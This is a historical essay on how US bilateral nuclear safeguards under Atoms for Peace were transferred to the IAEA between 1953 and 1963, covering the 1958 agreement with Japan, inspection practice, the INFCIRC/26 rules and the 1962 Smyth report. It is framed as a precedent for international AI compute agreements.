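# The transfer of US nuclear safeguards to the IAEA in the 1960s, and whether AI compute agreements could follow it

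## US inspection rights under Atoms for Peace, 1953–1963

In the 1950s the United States began supplying nuclear reactors and fuel to other countries for peaceful use, under bilateral agreements that let American inspectors check that the supplies were not put to military use. From 1963 it transferred these inspections, country by country, to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation. Japan came first, under a three-party agreement dated 23 September 1963 ("The World and Japan" Database, *Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Government of Japan*, 1963). By April 1965 eleven more countries had concluded similar agreements. The United States now attaches monitoring terms to its agreements on advanced AI chips and data centres abroad, and the question is whether an international body could take those over in the same way. In the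 nuclear case, the United States already had written rights over its exports and a modest practice of inspection under them to hand over.

### Why peaceful supplies can serve weapons

Reactors and atomic bombs both get their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei in a chain reaction. Uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains the reaction most readily, makes up only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, and enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors of American design use uranium enriched to a few per cent, which is too low for a bomb. Weapon designers want uranium enriched to nearer 90 per cent. Some research reactors use fuel of that grade, so a government could divert their fresh fuel directly to military use.

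Plutonium can also be used to make a bomb. The rest of the uranium in a reactor's fuel is almost all uranium-238, some of which turns into plutonium as it absorbs neutrons. A chemical plant can later dissolve the spent fuel and separate out the plutonium, a process called reprocessing. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told Congress that the Yankee power reactor in Massachusetts, with a heat output of 600 megawatts, could produce more than 100 kilograms a year (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, *International Agreements for Cooperation*, 1965).

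Diversion means taking nuclear material or equipment from its declared peaceful use to a military one. Safeguards are the record-keeping, reporting and inspection meant to detect diversion, and they do not physically stop it. According to an AEC staff paper of February 1965, which the committee printed with its hearings, safeguards prevent diversion only indirectly, to the extent that a government fears the consequences of discovery.

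### From Eisenhower's speech to the first agreements

In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that they would share basic atomic science but withhold its industrial applications until enforceable safeguards existed. Congress wrote that decision into the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 (Willrich 1966, *Safeguarding Atoms for Peace*). The Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations in 1946, would have had an international authority own and operate every critical nuclear plant. Its planners had considered letting governments run their own plants under inspection, but rejected this as too weak. States later settled on that weaker scheme because their leaders judged an imperfect system better than none (Ozga 2001, *The Principles of Nuclear Control*).

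The Baruch Plan failed, and Britain and the Soviet Union built their own weapons programmes. President Eisenhower tried another approach in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. *Atoms for Peace* (Eisenhower, 1953) proposed that the governments "principally involved", including the Soviet Union, contribute uranium and fissionable material from their stockpiles to a new international atomic energy agency. The agency would guard this material and allocate it for use in medicine, agriculture and electric power. Eisenhower saw it as an advantage that the plan could begin without "a completely acceptable system of world-wide inspection and control". The speech addressed the security of the stored material but did not say who would monitor it after a country had withdrawn it.

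Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which replaced the 1946 law and made exports possible. Section 123 of the Act governs cooperation agreements, which are two-country agreements on nuclear supply and its conditions. Each civil agreement or amendment had to be submitted to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, a body of senators and representatives, at least 30 days before it could take effect.

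The international agency took longer to set up. Eight states prepared a draft Statute by August 1955, and a group of twelve that now included the Soviet Union produced another in April 1956. A conference of 82 states amended and approved the text that autumn, and 70 of them signed it on 26 October 1956, according to *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957). The Statute entered into force on 29 July 1957, but the IAEA's first inspection rules did not come until January 1961.

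The US government did not want to delay its export programme for seven years. Seaborg told the Joint Committee that the government had put safeguards into its two-country agreements "as an interim measure", to launch the programme without undue delay. Henry Smyth, the American representative to the IAEA, added that member states disagreed about whether safeguards were desirable at all, apart from the technical details. Both men were speaking in 1965, during the handover, when it was convenient to call the earlier safeguards "interim". But the agreements themselves support their account, since from 1956 they included a clause that anticipated an international agency.

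There was little need for inspectors under the earliest agreements, because they covered research reactors and small quantities of uranium enriched to no more than 20 per cent. The AEC staff later described these limits as a self-applying safeguard. The United States kept only a right to observe the reactors and their fuel from time to time. Argentina, Brazil, Japan and the Republic of China signed the first of these agreements in 1955. Willrich notes that 39 civil agreements were in effect by the end of 1964, and that the AEC had distributed nuclear materials worth about $117.5 million abroad.

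### The rights in a cooperation agreement

Power reactors would produce large amounts of plutonium, so the earlier right to make occasional inspections was not enough for them. The AEC decided to secure broad rights first and work out the techniques later, since the large reactors were still some years off. From 1956, its more comprehensive agreements therefore included a standard set of safeguards articles. Australia signed an agreement on 22 June 1956, and the IAEA later took over inspections under it.

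The full text of the agreement with Japan of 16 June 1958, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement for Cooperation* (1958), shows how these articles worked. Some of the control lay in the terms of supply. Over the agreement's ten years, Japan could buy or lease fuel containing up to 2,700 kilograms of uranium-235, not counting whatever it returned. The fuel could be enriched to no more than 20 per cent, except that the AEC could choose to supply 90 per cent material for a testing reactor with a fuel load of no more than six kilograms. Japan could not build up a stock, because at any one time it could hold only enough fuel to load its agreed reactors, plus a working reserve to cover fuel that was cooling, in transit or being reprocessed.

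Article IX then set out what the United States could do to check on its supplies:

- **Design review.** It could examine the design of any reactor it supplied, and of any reactor that was to use American material, to make sure that the plant was for civil purposes and that inspectors could do their work there. The AEC could extend this to other equipment it thought relevant.
- **Records and reports.** It could require Japanese operators to keep and produce operating records, and could call for reports accounting for the material.
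- **Storage.** It could require Japan to deposit plutonium or enriched uranium that it was not using in a store of the AEC's choosing.
- **Access.** After consulting Japan, it could name inspectors with access to "all places and data necessary to account for" the material. They could make independent measurements. Either government could ask that Japanese officials accompany them.
- **Remedies.** If Japan broke the terms and did not put matters right within a reasonable time, the United States could suspend or end the agreement and demand the return of materials and equipment.

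Japan guaranteed that it would not use anything it received for atomic weapons, research on them or any other military purpose, and that it would not transfer any of it to another country without the AEC's consent.

These rights followed the material. If a Japanese reactor burned American fuel, the plutonium it made fell under the same controls, and so did anything Japan later produced with that plutonium. AEC staff called this principle "pursuit". It also covered fuel from any other source that Japan used in an American reactor. It did not cover a reactor that Japan designed, built and fuelled without American help.

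The agreement was strictest about reprocessing, the step that makes plutonium available for use. Japan could reprocess fuel of American origin only in AEC plants or in plants the AEC accepted, and could not alter the form or content of the spent fuel before then. The United States also had the first option to buy any plutonium beyond the needs of Japan's civil programme.

The safeguards articles in Argentina's agreement of June 1962 match Japan's almost word for word, although the agreement covers much smaller quantities (65 kilograms of uranium-235) and has a term of only two years. It is printed in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1962). Such uniformity must have made a later transfer easier, because an international inspectorate could take on much the same duties in each country.

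### The consultation clause and the IAEA Statute

The agreements also provided for consultation on transferring those duties to the IAEA, in a clause that Seaborg dated to 1956. In the Japanese version of 1958, the two governments affirmed their common interest in using the IAEA's services "as soon as practicable" and agreed to consult, at either's request, on how far the IAEA should administer the controls. Under Article IX, American rights applied except where the parties had agreed to replace them with IAEA safeguards.

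This required the two governments only to discuss a transfer, not to agree to one. But if the talks failed, either government could terminate the agreement, and Japan would then have to return all the nuclear material it had received. Termination would be harder on a country whose reactors depended on the fuel than on its supplier. By 1962 the terms were more specific. The Argentine agreement, and amendments that Brazil and the Republic of China signed in May 1962, provided that the parties could bring in IAEA safeguards without rewriting the agreement, and that American rights could be suspended while those safeguards applied.

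To take over US safeguards, the IAEA needed the legal power to inspect supplies that were not its own. Article III of its Statute, reprinted in *Safeguards Related Articles from the Statute of International Atomic Energy Agency*, allows it to apply safeguards to projects that it assists with materials, equipment or services. It may also apply them to a bilateral or multilateral arrangement if the parties request it, or to any of a state's nuclear activities if that state asks.

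IAEA assistance never became the main route to IAEA safeguards, as it would have under Eisenhower's proposed bank. By 1965 AEC staff thought the IAEA was unlikely to become a major supplier, and only a handful of countries, among them Finland, Mexico and Pakistan, had received American material through it. The handover instead used the route open to parties to an existing arrangement, which required both governments to make the request. The United States therefore could not assign its inspection rights to the IAEA over a recipient's objection, and this limit shaped the diplomacy of the following decade.

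Once safeguards apply, Article XII of the IAEA Statute allows the agency to examine designs, require records and reports, approve the means of reprocessing, call for the deposit of surplus plutonium and send inspectors. AEC staff described the language as almost identical to that of the American agreements, and it mostly is. Where the two differ, the IAEA usually has broader rights. Its inspectors have access "at all times", and to any person whose job involves safeguarded items; the 1958 agreement with Japan has neither phrase.

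The two systems differ more in what happens after a breach. Under a cooperation agreement, the United States decided for itself whether a breach had occurred and could cut off supplies. Under the Statute, inspectors report to the Director General, who informs the Board of Governors, the IAEA's executive body of member states. If the Board finds a breach, it calls on the state to remedy it and reports the case to all members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. If the state still does not comply, the Board may curtail assistance and ask for supplies back, and the IAEA may suspend the state's membership rights. Willrich, a former lawyer at the US arms control agency, doubted that anyone would use these steps in the foreseeable future, because he thought a government would hardly accept safeguards it did not mean to observe. But governments change and a reactor may run for decades,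 which weakens his argument.

Neither set of rights covered secret plants. Stieff Research and Development's *The International Atomic Energy Agency and International Safeguards* notes that the Statute has no provision for finding them, and attributes the omission to states' unwillingness to accept anything resembling espionage on their territory. A government could also openly run a domestically built plant without inspection, as long as nothing in it came under a safeguards agreement.

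### What an American inspector did

In July 1965 the AEC's Division of International Affairs wrote a short account of how its inspectors worked, which the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy printed as an appendix to that year's hearings. The division was describing its own agency's work, and it cautioned that practice varied. Most of the plants the inspectors had visited were research reactors and the workshops that made fuel for them.

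The division planned its inspections every six months. By then it used the IAEA's criteria to decide how often to visit: whether the country had a reprocessing plant, what kind of reactor it was inspecting, and what type and amount of nuclear material the reactor used or produced.

An inspection began in Washington, where the inspector compared the country's periodic reports on its holdings with the AEC's records of every shipment and listed each discrepancy to raise during the visit. The inspector paid particular attention to declared losses. Some material is always lost in cutting, machining and chemical processing, so the inspector compared these losses with past experience of similar processes and marked any that looked too large. About three weeks before the visit, the American embassy told the host government about the plan and the proposed itinerary.

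On arrival, the inspector visited the government agency responsible for the agreement. If the country kept central records, the inspector reviewed those first, partly because recent movements of material might change the itinerary. At each plant, the inspector compared the plant's, the country's and the AEC's records.

The inspector began the physical check after reviewing the paperwork. A reactor's fuel comes in fuel elements, metal-clad rods or plates that an inspector can count. Unused elements in cold storage were easy to check. The inspector counted them, compared their serial numbers with any listed in the shipping documents, and scanned a selection with a portable gamma-ray spectrometer. Uranium-235 gives off gamma rays of a characteristic energy as it decays, so the inspector could estimate how much an element held by comparing the intensity of those rays with a reading from a sample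 of known content.

Used elements are highly radioactive and are kept under water. The inspector counted these too, and looked for Cherenkov radiation, the glow around fuel that has been in a working reactor. Where possible, the operators raised an element towards the surface of the pool while the inspector watched the radiation reading rise. This confirmed that the object had been in a reactor core, but did not measure how much uranium or plutonium it contained.

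The running core was the real difficulty. In a pool-type research reactor an inspector could look down through the water and count the elements. In most others nobody could directly determine how much nuclear material the core contained, and the inspectors collected indirect signs instead. They read the main power meter, then checked it by calculating the heat that the cooling water carried away:

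heat output = water flow × heat capacity of water × rise in temperature

For example, if 120 kilograms of water pass through the core each second and leave 10 degrees warmer, the reactor is producing about 5 thermal megawatts, roughly the size of the US-fuelled reactor at Nahal Soreq in Israel. The inspectors also reviewed the strip charts from earlier weeks and noted the position of the control rods, which absorb neutrons to regulate the reaction. Sometimes they had operators exchange fuel elements to see whether the rod settings shifted as expected. Gamma readings around the experimental ports and cooling pipes independently confirmed that the reactor had been running, but revealed little else.

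The February paper noted that a reactor's power does not convert precisely into plutonium output, and that the operator controlled the instruments and could falsify the readings. An operator could also remove declared fuel, or could put undeclared uranium into the reactor to make plutonium, which AEC staff thought of as a diversion of neutrons. Counting the declared fuel would not reveal the undeclared uranium. AEC staff therefore held that the main task at a plutonium-producing reactor was to make sure that everything irradiated there, whatever its origin, went to a reprocessing plant under safeguards. Chemists at such a plant, in the United States or abroad, could analyse the spent fuel completely and finish the accounting, so the reprocessing clause was part of the measuring system as well as a restriction.

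Fuel workshops and laboratories held uranium as powder, solution, metal and scrap, which are easy to carry off but also easy to sample. Inspectors counted pieces, weighed containers and took samples back to AEC laboratories for analysis. At research sites, they finished by reviewing the experiments in detail to check that the work served no military purpose.

The visits that the division described did not involve seals or other physical devices to show whether anyone had moved material between inspections. This mattered little at small research reactors, because the fuel could be counted and removing much of it would often stop the reactor. It mattered more at large plants. Studies for disarmament talks had suggested that even an elaborate system with many staff could not detect diversions smaller than about 2 or 3 per cent of the material. At a reactor with Yankee's output, that would be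 two or three kilograms of plutonium a year.

An inspection in Indonesia in January 1965 shows the usual scale. The United States had supplied about three kilograms of uranium-235 and a 250-kilowatt research reactor, the size a university might own. Myron Kratzer, who directed the AEC's international division, told the Joint Committee that the Indonesians had received the inspector well and that he had accounted for all of the material. Senator Albert Gore, who was presiding, mentioned forecasts that the two countries would break diplomatic relations and asked how that would affect the agreement. Seaborg replied that the matter was under study in "the highest councils in Government". The AEC arranged its visits through the American embassy, so a break would have closed that channel while the uranium was still in Indonesia.

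## Writing the first IAEA inspection rules, 1957–1961

The IAEA could not take over American inspections until it had its own inspection rules. Its Statute listed what inspectors could do, but it did not specify how much uranium a country could hold before inspections began, which reactors were too small to inspect, or how often inspectors would visit. The Board of Governors did not settle these points until 31 January 1961, and then only for reactors with a thermal output below 100 megawatts.

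### Why the Statute was not enough

At first the Board handled safeguards case by case. It began with JRR-3, a Japanese research reactor whose natural uranium fuel Canada had in effect donated. According to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997), Canada and Japan hoped the project would put the Statute's safeguards articles into practice. In January 1959, after several days of discussion, the Board approved safeguards for this one reactor by 16 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions. At that pace even minor agreements would take the Board days, so several governors asked the IAEA's staff to draft general rules.

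Recipient governments had a different reason to want written rules, which was to know what they were accepting before they agreed to inspection. Inspection meant admitting foreign officials to their most advanced laboratories at the time, and Fischer, who worked at the IAEA from 1957, writes that the idea shocked many of them. The first stated purpose of the final text, contained in the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961), is to let a state consider in advance what safeguards its project would attract. The rules bound a state only once it signed a specific agreement with the IAEA, so a government could work out what they would mean for a planned reactor before deciding whether to sign.

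### The American arrangement with Euratom

Before the IAEA had any inspection rules, the United States agreed to leave inspection in much of Western Europe to Euratom, the atomic energy organisation of six countries, including France and West Germany. The United States and Euratom planned to build nuclear power plants with a total electrical output of 1,000 megawatts by the end of 1963. Under their agreement of 8 November 1958, Euratom would apply its own safeguards to American supplies. It promised to consult the IAEA, with the aim of making the two systems "reasonably compatible".

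Western Europe was the only region outside North America and the Soviet Union with plans for large-scale nuclear power, so Sterling Cole, the American Director General of the IAEA, saw the agreement as a serious blow. He sent an angry telegram to Lewis Strauss, then chairman of the AEC, in May 1958, and another to Eisenhower six days later. Robert McKinney, the American member of the Board, warned Washington that "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". Strauss took Cole's side at a meeting on 6 June, where the two men argued that other regions might copy Euratom to escape international inspection.

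The State Department and Eisenhower went ahead with the Euratom agreement anyway. They wanted strong Western European institutions that would bind West Germany to its neighbours, and Euratom already had a working safeguards system when the IAEA had none. According to Fischer, the agreement kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe until 1978.

Fischer also blames it for Soviet hostility to IAEA safeguards. The Soviet Union distrusted West Germany more than any other country, and with Euratom in charge of safeguards there, it had nothing to gain from helping the IAEA build an inspectorate. This may explain why Soviet opposition lasted, but not how it began. In the IAEA's *Official Record of the Forty-Fourth Plenary Meeting* (1960), the Canadian delegate, Wershof, says he had heard the Soviet speech against safeguards at least ten times, starting at the 1956 conference on the Statute.

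### The search for a common policy among suppliers

A country that insisted on inspecting its exports could lose customers to one that did not. Western suppliers discussed the problem in 1958, and delegates from Australia, Britain, Canada, South Africa and the United States met in London from 26 February to 3 March 1959. *Five-Power Discussions* (1959), the secret summary of their conclusions, recommended a common standard for all suppliers, "at least of the Western world". If that proved impossible, each of the five reserved the right to reconsider whether to apply safeguards at all.

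The delegates wanted "to buy time" until East and West could agree on disarmament, and did not expect a foolproof system. They also wanted the IAEA to carry out inspections wherever possible, because this would be cheaper and more uniform, and probably easier for recipients to accept. In Western Europe they had to make an exception for Euratom.

A draft model clause would have required supplier and recipient to bring in an international inspectorate from the start. If the two governments could not agree on the terms within a set number of months, the supplier could stop deliveries and demand its material back. This would have put more pressure on a recipient than the existing American clause, which only required consultation.

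The delegates agreed that four kinds of export should require safeguards: natural uranium, fissile material, reactors and enrichment plant. They left out reactor components because most were standard industrial goods, but governments were to make sure that no manufacturer shipped a whole reactor as undeclared parts.

They were less united on the details. Canada wanted to consider safeguards on the sale of reactor designs, because an industrial country with its own uranium could build a reactor from the plans and avoid inspection. Britain and the United States answered that nobody could control the export of information. Canada also worried that other suppliers would undercut it. In 1960 Wershof said that insisting on safeguards had not always been easy, and that Canada would have to reconsider if the others did not do the same.

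The United States wanted the strictest rules. It had favoured at least nominal safeguards on every reactor, however small, according to *Background on IAEA Safeguards Document* (1960), a State Department instruction to American embassies. Britain cared more about precision. Its expert complained in 1960 that the draft rules left too many questions to case-by-case decisions, which would overburden the Board and make agreements harder to conclude.

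South Africa exported uranium and had commercial reasons to be cautious about safeguards. In London it reserved its position on heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium, partly because it was considering producing heavy water itself. When Western governments met again in December 1960, South Africa offered to co-sponsor the final resolution only if countries could hold more natural uranium before safeguards applied. It got this concession, and the limit rose from 2 tonnes in the draft to 10 tonnes in the final rules.

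France did not attend the 1959 talks, although the five planned to approach it next. In 1957 it would accept Canadian controls on uranium only if Canada charged less than the price of uranium without controls, and Canada refused. France also wanted its own bomb, and first tested one in February 1960. That December, it told the other Western governments that it would vote for the IAEA's rules but would not sponsor them or speak in their favor.

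### Indian and Soviet objections

In June 1958 India proposed that the IAEA not set up a safeguards division for the time being. The Soviet Union and its allies supported the proposal, as did Egypt and Indonesia, but the Board rejected it by 17 votes to 6. The argument continued for two and a half years.

Homi Bhabha, who led India's atomic energy programme, told the IAEA's General Conference in September 1960 that the draft rules were non-discriminatory in form but would be very discriminatory in practice. Countries that could make their own reactors and fuel did not need the IAEA's help and would not be inspected, while countries that had to import them would be. Bhabha expected the rules to widen the gap between the two groups. Indian representatives said they would accept a system that applied to every country. They also maintained that natural uranium and reactor equipment were normal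 articles of commerce and should not be subject to safeguards.

India drafted an alternative, which Afghanistan, Burma, Ceylon and Indonesia co-sponsored. According to the US Atomic Energy Commission's *Report of US Delegation* (1961), recipients would give a simple promise of peaceful use and submit accounts for enriched uranium and plutonium above certain quantities. The IAEA could inspect only material of weapon strength, on a schedule negotiated with each state. Countries with little industry would face lighter safeguards because they were less able to divert material.

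The complaint about discrimination was accurate. No one was seriously proposing IAEA inspection for the countries that had nuclear weapons, or for Eastern Europe, and the Euratom countries had just been excused. The commercial argument was weaker. Natural uranium is a source of plutonium, and the IAEA's own example of a plant that needed the most frequent inspection was a natural-uranium reactor.

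Vasily Emelyanov, the Soviet delegate, objected to almost everything. He said it was premature to inspect peaceful reactors while the great powers were still making bombs, that safeguards would lull the public into thinking disarmament had begun, and that strict control would hamper scientific work. The Soviet Union was helping to build a research reactor in Egypt and had similar agreements with Iraq and Indonesia, all without inspection, and none of its partners had asked to come under the IAEA.

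Emelyanov gave the example of a new reactor in neutral Austria that used highly enriched uranium. He said the proposed rules would require inspectors to visit it every two months. This was an exaggeration. The IAEA's *Safeguards Against Diversion* (1960), a report by experts from seven countries, said that a 5-megawatt research reactor with 90 per cent enriched fuel needed fewer than two inspections a year. Austria voted for the resolution that Emelyanov was attacking.

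He had a stronger case when he said that the United States wanted to pass the unpleasant work of control to an international organisation. The United States did intend to hand over its inspections, and at least eight of its partners, including Brazil, Japan and Norway, announced at the conference that they were negotiating such a change. Emelyanov took this as evidence that the partners wanted less strict controls. Wershof replied that every Soviet argument was really a reason not to have signed the Statute, which the Soviet Union had signed.

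### From expert draft to final vote

The seven-country group had met in Vienna from 15 to 20 February 1960, after the Board failed to agree on an earlier draft. Gunnar Randers, a Norwegian physicist, chaired it, and its members came from Brazil, Britain, Czechoslovakia, France, India, the Soviet Union and the United States. They produced most of the final text in eleven meetings.

The Soviet and Czechoslovak experts opposed fixed numerical limits and wanted the Board to set limits for each project. They also thought that the IAEA should not judge a reactor's design by how easy it would be to inspect. India's objections to the system were more political than technical. Its expert also rejected universal thresholds for nuclear material, but he sided with the British, French and US experts on the figure that would govern the frequency of inspections, a measurement error of 0.2 kilograms. The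 full group could not agree on that figure and left it blank.

On 7 April 1960 the Board provisionally approved the rules by 16 votes to none, with five abstentions from the Soviet bloc, India and Ceylon. A telegram to the US State Department (1960) reported that the Board then voted 19 to 1 to send the text to the General Conference, where every member state has a vote. The Statute did not require this step, and Canada cast the only vote against it.

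The United States moved in a committee of the conference to keep India's alternative from coming to a vote, and the motion passed by 35 votes to 21. The full conference then took note of the Board's text by 43 votes to 19, with 2 abstentions, and asked the Board to consider the delegates' views before putting the rules into effect. The majority included Argentina, Iran, Pakistan and Thailand, so India could not claim to speak for developing countries in general. The IAEA's bulletin listed each country's vote (IAEA 1960).

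The Board gave its final approval on 31 January 1961, over Indian and Soviet opposition. Fischer gives the figures for earlier Board votes but not for this one.

### What INFCIRC/26 covered

The IAEA published the rules in March 1961 as INFCIRC/26. They distinguish between attaching safeguards to an item and applying them. Safeguards attached to a reactor stay with it until the conditions for attachment end. An unsafeguarded plant that processes safeguarded fuel comes under inspection only while the fuel is there.

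Safeguards applied to nuclear material that the IAEA supplied once the country's total stock of declared peaceful material passed 10 tonnes for natural uranium, or 200 grams for plutonium or fully enriched uranium. They also applied to plutonium that a reactor made from the supplied material, and to any reactor or processing plant that the IAEA supplied or substantially assisted. The Board could extend them to specialised equipment. Mines and ore-processing plants were exempt.

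Under one provision, if a country put safeguarded fuel into its own reactor and this more than doubled the power the reactor could reach, safeguards applied to all the plutonium it made. For example, a reactor that could produce 20 megawatts on domestic fuel and 45 with the safeguarded fuel would be fully covered. If it reached only 35 megawatts, the rule would not apply, and plutonium made from the domestic fuel alone could escape safeguards. The United States had wanted a threshold of one and a half times instead of two.

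The IAEA's rules were looser than the American agreements in other ways too. They covered only the first generation of plutonium, whereas American "pursuit" continued into later generations. They also allowed a country, with the IAEA's approval, to send spent fuel to a reprocessing plant outside safeguards if it placed an equal amount of other material under safeguards.

Reactors of less than 3 thermal megawatts were exempt from safeguards, as long as the exempted reactors in one country totaled no more than 6 thermal megawatts. Their fuel could still be subject to safeguards, but a country with no more than 1 kilogram of plutonium or fully enriched uranium faced only "nominal" ones, which meant one routine report a year and no routine visits.

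Partly enriched uranium counted for much less than its weight, because it is harder to use in a weapon. To find the fully enriched equivalent, the IAEA multiplied the weight of the uranium by the square of its enrichment:

equivalent (kg) = weight of uranium (kg) × (enrichment ÷ 100)²

The American supplies to Indonesia are an example. If the three kilograms of uranium-235 there were in fuel enriched to 20 per cent, the fuel contained 15 kilograms of uranium, which would have counted as 0.6 kilograms by this measure. Indonesia would then have qualified for nominal safeguards, and the IAEA would have had no reason to make a routine visit like the American inspector's in 1965.

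Where full safeguards applied, the IAEA examined the design of the plant and agreed with the state on a system of records, which the state had to keep for at least two years. The state normally sent routine reports twice a year, covering the operation of the plant and the whereabouts of the material. It had 48 hours to report an accident or an abnormal loss, and had to give two weeks' notice of any transfer that would change its safeguarded stock. Such reports could lead to a special inspection. The IAEA could also carry out a special inspection when unforeseen circumstances required immediate action, but then had to explain its reasons to the Board.

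### How often inspectors could visit

The number of routine visits depended on how much nuclear material a reactor used or could produce in a year, measured in kilograms of plutonium or its equivalent. Reactors with up to 1 kilogram received no routine visits. Above that, the maximum was one visit a year for up to 5 kilograms, two for up to 10, and so on, reaching six for between 25 and 30. In the IAEA bulletin's examples, a 2-megawatt research reactor with 90 per cent enriched fuel would receive at most one visit a year, and a 100-megawatt graphite reactor running on natural uranium would receive up to six.

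The London delegates had asked for at least six visits a year for reactors of 40 to 100 megawatts, but INFCIRC/26 allowed at most six.

The table set the frequency of visits so that the error in measuring the reactor's material between one visit and the next did not exceed 200 grams of plutonium or its equivalent. "Error" meant one standard deviation, a measure of how widely repeated measurements scatter. This limit did not ensure that inspectors would detect a diversion of 200 grams, because with an error of that size, chance alone would produce a larger discrepancy about one time in three.

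A rough estimate of the plutonium made between visits puts the figure in proportion. Suppose that a 100-megawatt reactor runs on natural uranium, operates 80 per cent of the time and makes 0.9 grams of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat, which is typical when fuel stays in the core only briefly. In two months it would produce:

100 megawatts × 61 days × 0.8 × 0.9 grams ≈ 4,400 grams

That is 4.4 kilograms, compared with about six in the Nagasaki bomb. The yearly total of about 26 kilograms falls in the table's six-visit band. Scaling Seaborg's figure for the Yankee reactor down to 100 megawatts gives closer to 3 kilograms in two months, because enriched fuel that stays longer in the core yields less plutonium for the same heat.

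The permitted error was between 4 and 5 per cent of the plutonium that the natural-uranium reactor made between visits. The disarmament studies had put the practical limit at 2 or 3 per cent, so the IAEA's target was demanding but not absurd. A government that took 200 grams between visits might well escape notice, but it would collect only 1.2 kilograms a year and would need five years to get as much plutonium as the Nagasaki bomb contained.

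A country could divert fuel much faster by removing a large part of it just after an inspection. The inspectors would find the elements missing when they returned, up to two months later, but by then a country with its own reprocessing plant might have begun to extract the plutonium. The rules counted a reprocessing plant as one factor in deciding how often to inspect, but it could not raise the number of routine visits above the maximum in the table.

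### Rules for inspectors

In June 1961 the Board approved a separate document on inspectors. A state could refuse a proposed inspector or later withdraw its consent. If it kept refusing, the Director General could refer the matter to the Board. Fischer attributes the document's caution to governments' fear of industrial and military espionage, which was stronger because the leading nuclear countries would be exempt.

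The IAEA had to give a state at least a week's notice of a routine inspection, including the inspectors' names and where and when they would arrive. The state could choose their route and send its own officials with them. So although the Statute gave inspectors access "at all times", they could not make routine inspections unannounced. The United States gave even longer notice of its own inspections. The Board also decided that inspectors had to be full-time IAEA staff, which ruled out officials on loan from national governments.

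INFCIRC/26 also allowed two states to transfer the safeguards in a bilateral agreement to the IAEA. If both states asked, the IAEA would administer the safeguards for a specified period, provided that the terms were consistent with its own procedures. The rules covered the research reactors that the United States had supplied under most of its agreements, but they did not cover a power reactor the size of Yankee until the Board extended them in 1963.

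## The US decision to transfer its inspections, 1961–1963

By early 1961, the consultation clauses and the IAEA's new rules legally allowed the United States to transfer most of its inspections, but the first transfer came only in 1963. Gorove notes in *Transferring U.S. Bilateral Safeguards to the International Atomic Energy Agency* that this was some time after an advisory committee under Henry Smyth had made its recommendations public.

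The US government was partly responsible for the delay. Harlan Cleveland, the Assistant Secretary of State responsible for international organisations, told Congress in August 1962 that until recently the government had not pushed very hard to involve the IAEA in its bilateral agreements. Officials had tended to think that the IAEA had to take over either everything, including fuel supply and finance, or nothing. The agency was too new to take over everything, so the United States continued as before.

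### The Smyth report

Cleveland appointed the committee in autumn 1961, with the AEC's agreement. Most of its eight members had worked for the AEC or its laboratories. Smyth represented the United States at the IAEA, and another member, Edward Trapnell, had been an assistant to its Director General, so the committee was unlikely to recommend giving up on the organisation. Two serving officials, Leland Haworth of the AEC and Richard Gardner of the State Department, helped write the report but did not sign it, because its recommendations went to their own agencies.

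The report, dated 19 May 1962, is an appendix to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *United States Policy Toward the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1962), the record of a hearing on 2 August. The committee began by judging that nuclear power was "on the threshold of economic attractiveness" in several technically advanced parts of the world. It expected that large reactors begun then could be ready in 1966 or 1967 and would compete with coal and oil where those fuels were expensive, at about 40 cents per million British thermal units. Every such reactor would make plutonium. The committee conceded that safeguards would not matter much if nuclear power did not spread.

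The forecast was open to doubt, partly because of figures that one of its signatories, Philip Sporn, had given Congress that spring. Sporn, until recently president of the American Electric Power Company, had presented figures in which nuclear power would not compete in 1973–78 even in high-cost areas of the United States. Chet Holifield, who chaired the Joint Committee, asked him about the gap of seven to eleven years between these figures and the forecast. Sporn answered that the figures were a manufacturer's, that he was more optimistic than they suggested, and that he would have slightly qualified the report's dates if he had noticed them in time. Haworth's argument depended less on dates. He told the hearing that nuclear power would reach a very high level within a few decades, and that a safeguards system could never be set up later if it was not in place from the beginning.

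In its chapter on safeguards, the committee explained why the original plan for the IAEA had not worked. The founders had assumed that many countries would soon want nuclear fuel and that uranium would stay scarce, so whoever controlled the supply could set conditions. Both assumptions proved wrong. The cost of nuclear power fell slowly, and prospectors found large reserves of uranium in the United States and Canada and significant deposits in many other places. By 1962 the world could produce more uranium than it would need for foreseeable military and commercial uses.

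This glut threatened safeguards. Some producers felt that inspection put off customers. The committee disagreed, but it saw a real possibility that governments would stop requiring inspection if a buyer refused it, and that a few years of such sales would break the system. It also wrote that all attempts to control atomic weapons faced a "nightmarish dilemma", because the more effective a scheme was, the less acceptable governments found it. The Baruch Plan, the most effective scheme, had failed. The IAEA's system was technically sound but only one step towards controlling the weapons.

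Above all, the committee recommended that the United States recognise the IAEA as the best means of spreading peaceful nuclear energy, and transfer to it the activities under existing bilateral agreements "wherever practical". These activities included the supply of fuel and equipment as well as inspection. The committee expected an international inspectorate to be more consistent than a set of national ones, and to relieve the United States of some of the work. It also thought the IAEA would become competent only by performing real tasks. It added that many newer states preferred to get help from an organisation they belonged to rather than from a great power, whose help could carry "the flavor of paternalism and the hint of dependence".

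The committee qualified its position. It admitted that international organisations were often cumbersome and slow, and accepted that worldwide safeguards could work without a transfer if every bilateral agreement contained provisions equivalent to the IAEA's. It also understood that American officials already had a policy of proposing to their partners that future supplies and the safeguards on them go through the IAEA. But the government had not decided how far to insist on this. Smyth told the hearing that the government must now make "clear sharp decisions" on whether to support nuclear power abroad, how important safeguards were, and whether it was really going to use the IAEA.

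### Separating the inspector from the supplier

Cleveland's answers were yes; very important; and yes, but only case by case. More usefully, he explained how the State Department's thinking had changed. The old idea was that the IAEA would get into inspection by being the channel for money, fuel or both. Cleveland now thought it clear that an inspectorate did not need to handle money, and he questioned whether it needed to handle fuel. In his view, the IAEA could simply become a third party to agreements that the United States kept negotiating with each country.

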